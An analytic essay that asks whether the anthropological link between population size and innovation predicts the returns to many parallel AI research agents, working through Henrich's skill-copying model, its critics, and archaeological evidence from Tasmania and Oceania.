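# Does the link between population size and innovation predict the returns to many parallel AI researchers?

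## The argument from human populations to AI researchers

Many anthropologists and economists hold that, other things equal, a larger population produces more innovations or keeps more of those it already has. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply this claim, known as the population-size effect, to machines. A company that can run one AI system capable of research can run a great many copies of it, and if larger populations made human societies more inventive, more copies might do the same for AI research. The strength of this inference depends on what the human evidence shows and on how closely a population of AI copies resembles a population of people.

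The argument from human populations starts from cumulative culture, which is know-how that builds up over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent alone. For example, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) point out in *Innovation in the collective brain* that at least 22 people had made incandescent lightbulbs before the version that sold. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, whom children learn to credit with the invention (Swan in Britain), improved and popularized it.

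Michael Muthukrishna, of the London School of Economics, and Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, describe a society as a collective brain: a network of people who innovate by learning from one another. They argue that an invention no more needs a particular genius than a thought needs a particular neuron. New ideas come from lucky accidents, from recombining old ideas and from small improvements. A larger population plausibly helps with all three, since it has more accidents and more ideas to combine. Connectedness, meaning how many others each person can learn from and how quickly findings spread, also matters because people can only combine ideas that reach them.

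Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) later restate the argument in *What Makes Us Smart?*, adding that the same person will look more creative in a larger population than in a smaller one because more of the ingredients are available. They say that larger populations are generally better for innovation, but that connectedness has an optimum beyond which more links slow innovation down.

### AI researchers in late 2026

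A parallel AI researcher is one of many instances, or running copies, of an AI model that do research at the same time, each started on its own task and keeping its own notes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned an open problem in AI training to nine agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code and ran experiments in its own isolated computing environment, and all nine posted their findings to a shared forum. Other deployments are far larger. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a search through data from millions of brain cells; EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) counted 1,946 agents. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) report a standing community that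 has involved some ten thousand agents in all, with labs that compete for computing time. Its first broad assignment was to improve the training of language models.

AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined one company with access to its internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This estimate covers AI's total contribution and doesn't separate the effect of running many agents at once from the effect of each agent's quality.

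### Who draws the inference

The phrase "intelligence explosion" usually refers to a single AI system that improves itself faster and faster. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say this picture is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence were social. They argue that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rediscover all of it, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge from people's heads into institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

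Evans and his co-authors see AI as a continuation of this series. Language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication, and an agent can now fork into two versions, or hand subtasks to new copies and recombine the results. They expect eight billion people to interact eventually with trillions of agents. They also cite evidence from within single models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce something like a debate between different perspectives. Experiments that primed and amplified this debate indicated that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

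This is decent evidence that argument improves reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of having more agents, and the essay does not estimate how discovery grows with their number. The essay recommends putting as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

The numerical version is easier to find in conversation than in journals. Dwarkesh Patel put it to Henrich in *Joseph Henrich*, a 2025 interview for his podcast. Patel was speaking of future systems that can do anything a person can do on a computer, not current models. Nobody would have to teach such a system from childhood, since a copy has everything the original knows. The copies could pass on their internal states directly instead of putting them into words, and "the population size can grow arbitrarily large". Patel asked whether these AIs wouldn't make a world that we could hardly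 recognize, if a collective brain is as good as its size and its connections. He imagined billions of them in immediate contact, and a successful company copied a thousand times and set to work on a thousand different engineering problems. Patel called these ideas intuition pumps, and they are best read as thought experiments that show why the inference is tempting. Henrich saw great potential in the idea but worried, among other things, that such a population would be too uniform.

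Another argument for the same conclusion hardly relies on culture. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman treated computing power as a number of workers, since twice as many computers can run twice as many AI workers, and these can do different jobs. He then cited the history of computer chips. Over a period in which computing per dollar rose about a million-fold, research effort, measured here by the size of the labour force, rose 18-fold. Output therefore doubled about twenty times while labour doubled a little over four times.

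The feedback comes from using AIs as researchers. On Shulman's figures, each doubling of computing makes the next one harder, so the industry needs about 16% more researchers to keep up its pace. But if AIs do the research, a doubling of computing also doubles the number of researchers, and most of the extra researchers can speed up progress. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling of computing takes twelve months, the second takes about seven and the third is shorter still. This is recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more research. Shulman thought that AIs as capable as people, running on about a year's chip production, could increase the relevant workforce from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

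Patel's version of the argument depends on the AIs learning from one another, while Shulman's requires only that an added worker adds work. The anthropological evidence therefore bears more on Patel's version and the economic evidence more on Shulman's, although the two often appear together.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the inference needs five premises.

1. Larger and better-connected populations innovate more.
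2. Their numbers and links are the cause.
3. The relation holds far outside the range in which anyone has observed it, and it holds for frontier research.
4. Copies of an AI model count as members of such a population.
5. No other input to research runs short first.

The conclusion is that very many AI researchers working at once will greatly speed up progress. If some of that progress improves AI, the speed-up may also reinforce itself.

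Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because the causation could run the other way. Better tools feed more people, and in Muthukrishna and Henrich's own simulation of brain evolution, useful knowledge lets more individuals survive. Wealth or a good location might also raise both population and invention. One remedy is to study population changes unrelated to invention. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study of American counties by Winkler and colleagues, which used differences in immigration between counties caused by famines in Eurasia and the routes of railway lines.

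Premise 3 is hard to support because it extrapolates a long way. Going from tens of thousands of researchers to hundreds of millions multiplies the workforce by roughly ten thousand. The kind of work also changes. Much of the anthropological evidence concerns toolkits and craft skills, and a relation that holds for those might not hold for a problem that the best specialists in a field have failed to solve.

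Premise 4 depends on what makes someone a member of a collective brain. Researchers who study human populations distinguish the census population from the effective cultural population, the number of people who share information. A thousand agents that never exchange results have a census population of a thousand, but each belongs to an effective cultural population of one. A shared forum solves that problem, but copies of a model still begin with the same knowledge and habits. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that nominally distinct agents may share systematic errors, and treats human social theory as only a starting point for thinking about them.

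Research also needs inputs other than researchers. In the community that Asaria and colleagues built, proposals and reviews use few resources, whereas experiments draw on a limited supply of computing. Shulman qualified his own argument similarly, saying that any input AI cannot supply eventually becomes a bottleneck. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours, and they expect the bottleneck in their field to move to designing good tests.

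The consequences depend on which premise is false. If premise 4 is false, AI researchers may still add labour in Shulman's sense, but studies of human collective brains are no longer evidence of how much that labour contributes. If premise 5 is false, the first thousand agents may help enormously and the next million hardly at all.

### What "more innovation" can mean

People who argue about population and innovation often mix up three quantities: the stock of know-how that a population keeps, the number of new ideas it has per year, and the growth rate of efficiency. Counts of the tools on an island measure the stock. Patents per year are a rough measure of new ideas. Claims about accelerating AI usually concern the growth rate of efficiency, such as how much less computing a given task needs each year. Henrich and Muthukrishna distinguish the first two. They expect a larger population both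 to have ideas faster and to settle at a higher level of know-how, because it is less likely to lose a rare skill by chance.

A society can have a higher level of technology than another even if that level has stopped rising. Imagine an island whose people invent 10 techniques a year and forget 1% of what they know each year. Their stock settles at 1,000 techniques, where gains and losses balance. A larger island with 20 inventions a year and the same rate of forgetting settles at 2,000. An archaeologist who counted tools would correctly find twice as many on the larger island, but neither island's stock of techniques would be growing.

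Efficiency can also grow more slowly even when the number of new ideas per year stays the same. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas a year, each of which cuts the remaining computation needed for some task by 0.5%. After a year, the task needs about 39% less computation. Later, when the easy savings are gone, each idea cuts the remaining computation by only 0.1%, so 100 ideas reduce it by less than 10%. The laboratory is as inventive as before, measured by ideas per year, but it would now need about 500 ideas a year to match its old pace.

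### Three shapes of returns

The claim that a larger population innovates more doesn't specify how much more, even when everyone means the same quantity by innovation. Suppose 100 researchers have 100 ideas a year. Under proportional returns, each added researcher brings as many ideas as the last. Under a power law, each doubling of the researchers multiplies the number of ideas by the same factor. The standard growth model in economics takes this form, raising research effort to a power λ, called the parallelization exponent. If λ = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the pace of new ideas. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the researchers adds the same number of ideas, say 50.

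| Researchers | Ideas per year, proportional | Ideas per year, power law (λ = 0.5) | Ideas per year, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 141 | 150 |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 432 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 764 |

A power law can also give more than proportional returns if its exponent is above 1. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite work by Bettencourt and colleagues that found such exponents for patents in cities. With an illustrative exponent of 1.2, a city ten times as large would have about 16 times the patents.

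In the table, the power law and the logarithm give nearly the same number of ideas up to 400 researchers. With data only up to that point, the two would be hard to tell apart, and either would support the claim that larger groups have more ideas. At a million researchers, the power law gives thirteen times as many ideas as the logarithm. Under the logarithm, going from half a million researchers to a million adds 50 ideas a year, the same as going from 100 to 200.

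## Why larger populations might keep and create more know-how

The best-known model of the population-size effect implies roughly logarithmic returns. Henrich (2004) proposed it in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain how Tasmanians could have lost useful tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. The same mechanism can also improve skills.

### Learning from the best of many

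The model follows a single skill, such as making fishhooks, in a population of N people. Each person has a skill score, and in every generation N new learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, and the copying loss, a, is the gap between the expert's score and the learners' most common score. Learners also guess, misremember and experiment, so their scores vary, and b measures that spread. Occasionally a learner surpasses the expert, and the next generation copies that learner instead.

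A larger population helps because its best attempt is usually better. Henrich explains this by the number of teachers a learner can choose from. A learner with only one option can expect an average teacher, and loses some of that teacher's skill in copying. With two, the better one is usually above average. With enough teachers, the best is so far above average that even a learner who copies poorly ends up better than average.

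To get an equation, Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians often use for extreme events such as floods. Three steps lead to the result:

1. The best of N people scores, on average, b ln N above the population's average. Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which rises by about 0.69 each time N doubles.
2. The learners' most common result is a below this expert's score.
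3. The learners' average is 0.577b above their most common result, because a few lucky results pull it up.

Adding these terms gives the equation:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The copying loss lowers skill, while variation among learners and a larger population raise it. This variation helps even when most of it consists of mistakes. If everyone copied the expert with the same error, nobody would surpass the expert, and a larger population would have no one better to learn from.

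### The population below which skill declines

Skill holds steady when the expert's lead over the average equals the average loss in copying, which happens when the population N equals e^(a/b − 0.577). With a = 7 and b = 1, the average loss is 6.42 and the break-even population is about 616.

With these values, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the expert. A population of 100 produces such a learner in fewer than one generation in ten, and its average skill falls by about 1.8 units per generation, even though everyone copies the best person available. A population of 1,000 produces about one per generation, which is just enough for slow improvement.

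Harder skills need a much larger population to keep them from declining. Raising a, the skill's difficulty, from 7 to 9 increases the break-even population from 616 to about 4,550. Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* simulates both skills. When the population drops from 5,000 to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder one starts to decline. A single drop in population could therefore cause a society to lose its most complex tools but keep its simple ones.

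### What changes when copying is digital

A computer can copy a file without error. In Henrich's equation, perfect replication sets both a and b to zero, so know-how is neither lost nor improved. AI researchers who start from exact copies make progress only by trying something different afterwards. A simple way to represent this is to set a to zero and leave b at 1.

| Learners | Gain per generation, a = 7 | Gain per generation, a = 0 |
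|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | 5.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 7.49 |
| 10,000 | 2.79 | 9.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.39 | 14.39 |

Going from a thousand learners to a million raises the gain about 15-fold when a = 7, but only about 1.9-fold when a = 0. The absolute increase is 6.9 units in both cases, but the proportional increase is much larger with lossy copying because a thousand learners are then barely above break-even. Digital copying removes most of that loss. The steep response of a small island society is therefore a poor guide to AI agents, because it depends on people copying poorly.

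Setting a to zero is also too generous because it implies that 63% of learners outdo the expert, whereas most attempts to improve a good method fail. Henrich's a combines what a learner loses in copying with how hard the expert is to beat, and computers remove only the copying loss.

Suppose instead that each agent takes an exact copy of the best method, changes it, and discards the change unless it helps. With the same values as before, a = 7 and b = 1, about one change in 1,100 is an improvement. Skill now never falls, so there is no break-even population. The average gain per round is about 0.09 with 100 agents, 0.74 with 1,000, 2.8 with 10,000 and 7.4 with a million. While improvements are rare, the gain is close to proportional to the number of agents, because ten times as many agents find nearly ten times as many improvements. Once several agents succeed in every round, the gain grows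 only logarithmically, because only the best success is copied in the next round. The gain would be larger if the agents could combine their separate successes.

Digital copying may also reduce b, the spread that produces improvements, if copies of one model try much the same things. Doubling that spread can raise the gain more than multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand. With a = 0, a million researchers with half the spread gain 7.2 units per generation, slightly less than a thousand with the full spread.

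The equation also gives progress per generation, and a generation of AI research might last hours. Halving the length of a generation doubles progress per year, whereas doubling the number of agents from 1,000 to 2,000, with a = 0, raises it by only 9%.

### What a unit of skill means

Skill has no natural unit in this model. A score could measure how straight an arrow is or how many fish someone catches, and a 15-fold rise on one scale might not be a 15-fold rise on another.

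If the score is efficiency itself, percentage growth slows when the gain per generation is constant. A gain of 7.39 units raises a score of 10 by 74%, but raises a score of 1,000 by 0.7%.

If the score is the logarithm of efficiency, a steady gain means steady percentage growth. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.05, which have the same ratio as 7 and 1, a thousand learners improve efficiency by about 2.5% per generation, and a million by about 45%. Treating the score as a logarithm is closer to what people mean by the pace of AI progress, but nothing in Henrich's model is a reason to prefer it. The size of b also has to come from evidence. With a = 7 and b = 1 on a logarithmic scale, a million learners would multiply efficiency about 1,600 times in one generation, which no human craft has done.

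### How the distribution of results sets the return to numbers

The logarithm in Henrich's equation comes from the Gumbel distribution. Other distributions give very different returns to the same number of attempts. The table shows the average best result from a normal distribution (the bell curve); an exponential distribution, whose upper tail has the same shape as the Gumbel's; and a Pareto distribution, in which very large results are much more common. In this Pareto example, doubling a value cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter.

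| Attempts | Best result, normal | Best result, exponential | Best result, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

The best of N draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as the square root of ln N, so a thousand times as many attempts improve it only about 1.5-fold. The same increase in attempts nearly doubles the best draw from an exponential or Gumbel distribution, which grows as ln N. It raises the best draw from a Pareto distribution 32-fold, because that draw grows as a power of N, here the square root. The shape of the distribution also depends on how results are measured. If the logarithm of efficiency has an exponential tail, efficiency itself has a Pareto tail.

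Krist Vaesen, a philosopher of science and technology, tested how much Henrich's result depends on the Gumbel distribution. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Vaesen replaced it with a normal distribution of the same variance. Larger populations could still sustain harder skills, but the effect was weaker, and it took a bigger fall in population to explain a given loss of skill. Vaesen doubted that the adults who teach a craft differ as extremely as a Gumbel distribution implies.

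Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reopened the argument with a broader critique of demographic explanations in archaeology. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that repeatedly selecting the best tends to produce a Gumbel distribution, and that a modest difference in size hardly matters in a model meant to establish a qualitative point. Henrich had also tried a logistic distribution in the original paper and found the same pattern.

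Their reply supports the claim that a population-size effect can exist. It is less convincing on the choice of distribution, because an ordinary learner's result is not itself the best of many results. That choice matters for extrapolation, since two models that agree on the direction of the effect can differ several-thousandfold in the population they require. A skill with an average copying loss of 6.42 units needs 616 people to sustain it under the Gumbel distribution with b = 1, but about two million under a normal distribution of equal variance.

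### Research as search

In economics, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a similar model of invention to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In the model, researchers draw possible production techniques at random. A technique that beats the best one known is a breakthrough and results in a patent. Breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

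In the simplest case, every draw comes from one fixed distribution. After 1,000 draws, the next draw has a one in 1,001 chance of being the best so far. After a million draws, the chance is about one in a million. This holds for any continuous distribution, thin-tailed or not. Under this assumption, a constant number of researchers will find fewer breakthroughs each year. A steady flow of breakthroughs requires the number of draws to grow by a constant percentage each year. A sixfold increase over forty years is growth of about 4.6% a year.

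The distribution then determines how much each breakthrough improves on the previous best technique. Growth in such a model can continue at a steady percentage rate only if the upper tail is Pareto, so that each doubling of the total number of draws multiplies the best technique's productivity by the same factor.

Henrich's learners start from the current best, whereas these researchers keep searching the same pool. A permanent increase in numbers therefore raises the gain in every later generation in Henrich's model, but in the fixed pool it speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose a field has made a million draws and adds 10,000 a year. With the Pareto distribution from the table, efficiency grows by about 0.5% a year. If the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold, they make a million draws a year. Efficiency rises by about 41% in the first year, 22% in the second and 15% in the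 third, and the growth rate keeps falling even though the researchers stay.

Much of the case for many AI researchers depends on whether discoveries open up new regions to search, as in Henrich's model, or use up a fixed stock of possibilities. A large workforce keeps helping if discoveries open up new regions, but even an enormous one speeds up progress only temporarily if the stock is fixed. Real research presumably involves some of both.

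Larger populations may also gain from combining ideas. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that growth can be exponential without a Pareto distribution if the number of draws grows combinatorially. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations, counting every possible subset, and twenty allow more than a million. Since the best of N draws from an exponential distribution grows as ln N, doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the best result. This return is far better than the logarithm alone would suggest, and it supports the emphasis on recombination in Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of the collective brain. However, the combinations still have to be tested, and a laboratory that can test only a thousand recipes gains little from having a million possible ones.

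### Many groups instead of one

Henrich's N is the effective cultural population, which can be larger than any single band or village. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) simulated such a population in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, with many small groups spread over a landscape and people moving between them. Each child first learned from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult. Every simulation started with a skill score of 10 and ran for 100 generations.

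Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more barely raised average skill. Higher density did raise it, because groups that were closer together exchanged more people. In one simulation, half the landscape had ten times the density of groups of the other half. Skill stayed higher in the dense half throughout, even though people could cross the boundary. When the two halves were equally dense but people in one moved over longer distances, skill stayed higher in that half.

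Migration brings in people with different levels of skill, which gives learners a better choice of teachers. Powell and his co-authors calculated how many adults a group needed to keep a skill, with and without migration. Migration had the same effect as enlarging an isolated population, and it helped most with difficult skills.

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, however, criticizes the common practice of equating effective population size with the number of people who share information, because how they pass it on also matters. Two forums with the same number of members could therefore have different effective populations, for instance if everyone on one forum copies the same few contributors.

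### Whether learners can find the best

In Powell and his co-authors' model, learners were more likely to choose teachers who were further ahead in skill. Vaesen reran the model with other rules for choosing teachers. Population size made almost no difference beyond very small groups when learners chose at random, and no difference at all when they preferred teachers with common levels of skill.

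Henrich's model assumes that everyone finds the best teacher. Vaesen also noted that this assumption is cautious when the model is used to explain losses of skill, since skill would decline more easily if people chose worse teachers, but optimistic when the model is used to explain gains. The argument about AI researchers concerns gains, so the assumption is optimistic there.

Henrich and colleagues answered that purely random copying is a special case, and that Henrich's original paper already covered it. If learners copy the best person only part of the time and their parents otherwise, gains and losses shrink in proportion (at 10% of the time, they are a tenth as large), but the break-even population stays the same. The effect of population size disappears only if nobody ever seeks out skill. They also cited laboratory studies in which people preferred successful models to common ones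 when the options clearly differed in payoff, and field evidence that Aka foragers learn from great hunters. In a mathematical model they cited, by Lehmann and colleagues, larger populations keep more separate traits even under random copying, because small populations lose more by chance.

The defenders have the stronger argument about human crafts, since people plainly do notice who catches the most fish. But Vaesen also found something that matters more for very large populations. Even with Powell's original rule, populations of 250 and 1,000 sustained nearly the same level of skill. Under that rule, learners choose among all the adults who are better than their parents, so in a large population only a few of them learn from any one outstanding person. In Henrich's model, the logarithmic benefit of population size keeps growing only because everyone finds the single best person, however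 large the population.

AI agents could come closer to that ideal than people do. If every experiment produces a reliable score, a program can rank a million results. Where quality is harder to judge, more results also mean more plausible but inferior ones. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* argues that in human societies, accumulation tracks the number of people when performance is easy to judge, but that people may eventually face too many similar options to choose well among them.

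The best choice must also remain the best for long enough. In the simulations of *Pathways to cultural adaptation*, larger populations became more proficient when the value of each skill was stable, but population size had no effect when those values changed frequently.

### The rising cost of learning

In Henrich's equation, skill can rise forever because the thousandth improvement is as easy to learn as the first. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, instead makes the copying loss proportional to existing skill. Skill then stops rising when the loss cancels the gain from selecting the best. This ceiling is proportional to 0.577 + ln N for a population of N, so it is about 1.9 times as high for a million people as for a thousand.

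In Mesoudi's more detailed simulation, each person has a fixed amount of effort, set at 1,000 units in the main runs. Copying an existing trait took 5 units, and each attempt at a new one took 10. Traits came in a sequence, and a learner had to master each one before trying the next, as with arithmetic and algebra. Someone who had to copy 200 traits had no effort left for invention. Mesoudi saw signs of the same pressure in real science, where the age at which Nobel laureates and notable inventors were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000.

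Each step in the sequence had 100 possible variants, about half of them worthless. When learners could pick the best variant of every trait from anyone in the population, the ceiling rose with ln N up to about 100 people and then levelled off, because by then somebody had usually found the best variant and extra people only found it again. When learners had to copy everything from the one most successful person, they took on bad variants along with good ones, and the ceiling levelled off only at around 1,000 people. When learners copied at random, population size had no effect.

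A copied AI model starts with what its original has already learned, so it avoids much of the time spent on education. Copying would therefore raise the ceiling that exists because learning takes up a lifetime. It would not raise the other limit in the simulation, the number of variants worth finding at each step, so a million agents facing 100 options will mostly duplicate one another's work.

Mesoudi also let accumulated knowledge reduce the effort needed to copy and invent. Progress was slow at first, then accelerated sharply, and stopped when that effort reached the minimum the model allowed. This feedback is close to what people mean by recursive improvement.

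### When the parts of a skill depend on one another

All the models described so far treat skill as a score that people can raise a little at a time. Complex techniques may not improve that way, since changing one part can spoil the others. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) follows the social scientist Herbert Simon in defining complexity by how densely a thing's parts interact.

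They represented a technique as a string of up to 50 elements, each in one of two states. An element's contribution to the whole depends on its own state and on the states of a chosen number of others. Learners copy the string with occasional errors, and each error changes the contribution of every element that depends on the altered one. The researchers then compared populations of different sizes over 100 generations.

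Populations of 500 outperformed populations of 10 when a technique's elements were largely independent. The advantage vanished when the elements depended heavily on one another and learners chose teachers in proportion to their success. In one case, where a technique had 50 elements that each depended on 30 others and had a 1% chance of being miscopied, a population of 10,000 had no statistically significant advantage over a population of 10. The best people stood out too little for learners to pick them reliably. Good techniques also didn't survive copying, because 40% of copies contained at least one error and any error could disrupt most of the technique.

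When learners could always identify the single best person, larger populations regained most of their advantage. Henrich and colleagues replied that the rival model therefore reproduces Henrich's result when it uses his assumption. They added that many of the error rates were so high that learners ended up with practically random techniques, and that the model doesn't explain how people could have developed such fragile techniques. These are fair objections to the model as an account of prehistory, but they don't undermine its narrower finding that the benefit of a larger population depends on recognizing the best technique and copying it accurately.

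Software can satisfy the second condition. An exact copy of a program doesn't decay, however many of its parts interact. Improving the program is harder. In the most interdependent version of the model, each of the 50 elements depends on all the others, so changing any element replaces all 50 contributions with new random values between 0 and 1. Overall quality is the average of these values, which follows a nearly normal distribution. The best of a thousand such attempts scores about 0.63 on average, and the best of a million about 0.70.

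## What archaeology and ethnography show about population and technology

Tasmania seems to be an excellent test of Henrich's model. Rising seas isolated the island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, so a change in technology can't have caused the change in population. From then on, the islanders could learn only from one another. Most estimates of their number just before British colonization in 1803 fall between 3,000 and 15,000.

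### The Tasmanian case

In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated shell middens (heaps of discarded shells) in northwest Tasmania. He found no fish bones less than about 3,500 years old, and bone points disappeared at about the same time. He suggested that a small, isolated population had forgotten how to fish, lost many of its tools and perhaps even lost the ability to make fire. By Henrich's count, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more.

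Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, dispute almost every part of this account. They trace the "hundreds" to Jones, who had set the Tasmanians' tools against a rough combined total for several mainland peoples. Like-for-like counts exist for the food-getting tools of five Aboriginal peoples:

| People | Home | Kinds of tool | Tool parts in all |
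|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwi | Island | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | Island | 11 | 15 |
| Groote Eylandt | Island | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | Mainland | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | Mainland | 16 | 42 |

The Tasmanian toolkit was small by these figures, but not exceptionally so. The counts still support Henrich more than his critics allow, because all three island peoples had fewer kinds of tool and fewer tool parts than either mainland people. But five cases are weak evidence, and the islands differ from the Australian interior in food and climate as well as in isolation.

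The loss of fishing is also uncertain. Some historical records describe Tasmanians eating fish, and one researcher has argued that the fish bones in the older layers came from the stomachs of butchered seals. If the Tasmanians did give up fishing, they may have chosen to. Shellfish and seals gave them plenty of protein, and fish would not have supplied carbohydrates. The first farmers in Britain ate no seafood even near the coast, and their population apparently grew fast.

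Bone points are the only tools that the Tasmanians definitely stopped making. They are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters. In Henrich's model a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, so the Tasmanians should have lost canoes before bone points. The timing also fits the model poorly, because a skill should start to decline in the first generation after the population falls below break-even, but the points lasted until about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island's isolation. Perhaps the Tasmanians no longer needed the points, which may have been used to make clothes, as conditions changed.

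Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one example. They added that archaeologists should consider all the skills associated with a tool. If people used the bone points to sew fitted clothing, the lost skill was tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. Nobody has shown that they used the points this way, though it is possible. Tasmania's population shrank and a tool later disappeared, but there are several plausible reasons for the loss.

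### Fishing tools in Oceania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that 10 Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool in each society and calculated the average number of parts per tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which has 16.

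Kline and Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times the people and about 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. A power law through these two points would have an exponent of about 0.31, so each doubling of the population would bring about 24% more kinds of tool. The link between population and tools held after Kline and Boyd controlled for how intensively ethnographers had studied each society and for the risk of food shortages.

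The sample of ten societies was small. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) tested the same idea on 40 groups of farmers and herders from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. They counted every tool for getting, processing or storing food. Population size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, used as proxies for the risk of food shortage, made no significant difference.

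### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of going hungry

Studies of hunter-gatherers mostly point to risk, rather than population size, as the reason some groups have more complex tools. Where a failed hunt could mean starvation, people have good reason to make specialized tools, which tend to have more parts. Mark Collard's research group has tested this explanation, known as the risk hypothesis, against population size several times. The review by Collard and colleagues lists eight studies, some by other researchers, that compare population with at least one rival explanation.

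| Sample | What the researchers measured | Link with population? | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 island societies, Oceania | Marine tools and their parts | Yes | – |
| 40 farming and herding groups | Food-related tools and parts | Yes | – |
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups worldwide | Food-getting tools and parts | No | Environmental risk |
| The same 20 groups, reanalysed | The same, with extra measures | No | Risk and mobility |
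| 49 hunter-gatherer groups | Food-getting tools and parts | Not after controls | Environmental risk |
| 85 hunter-gatherer groups, western North America | All material items and techniques | No | Environmental risk |
| Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Types of stone point | No | Global temperature |
| Central California, 950 to 700 years ago | Switch from nets to hooks | Judged unlikely | Cost of working in teams |

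The California case shows how researchers can separate the explanations. Nets yield more food per hour than a hook and line, yet people there gave up nets while their population was shrinking. They switched quickly to new kinds of hook, which one person could use without a team. If they had been gradually losing the skill to fish with nets, they should have slowly returned to an older technique.

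All six negative results concern hunter-gatherers or their archaeological remains, and both positive ones concern people who produced food. In 2013, Collard and colleagues offered three possible reasons for this difference. Food shortages might shape the tools of hunter-gatherers more than those of farmers. Hunter-gatherers might have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for their small numbers. Or population size might matter only above some threshold, since the largest hunter-gatherer group in their earlier sample had about 12,000 people and many farming groups were far larger.

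Some individual cases also don't fit a simple rule linking population size to technology. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, an earlier critique of the Tasmanian argument, argued that models based on population size contradict the ethnographic record of hunter-gatherers. Two Inuit groups in Greenland, for example, had complex equipment although each could draw on the knowledge of only a few hundred people.

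### The exchange of 2016

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, published in *PNAS* in April 2016, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues counted two of the eight tests as evidence for the theory and six as evidence against it. They doubted even the favourable two, because neither study had controlled for specialization. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith gets more practice than someone who also farms, so specialization can make tools more complex even though fewer people practise each craft.

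They also questioned Henrich's account of what happens when skill declines. Suppose a community catches 100 fish a day with nets, then loses some members to disease and catches only 90. In Henrich's account, people switch to an easier method, such as fishing with a hand line. But the community might instead practise more, trade for food or, with fewer people to feed, keep using nets.

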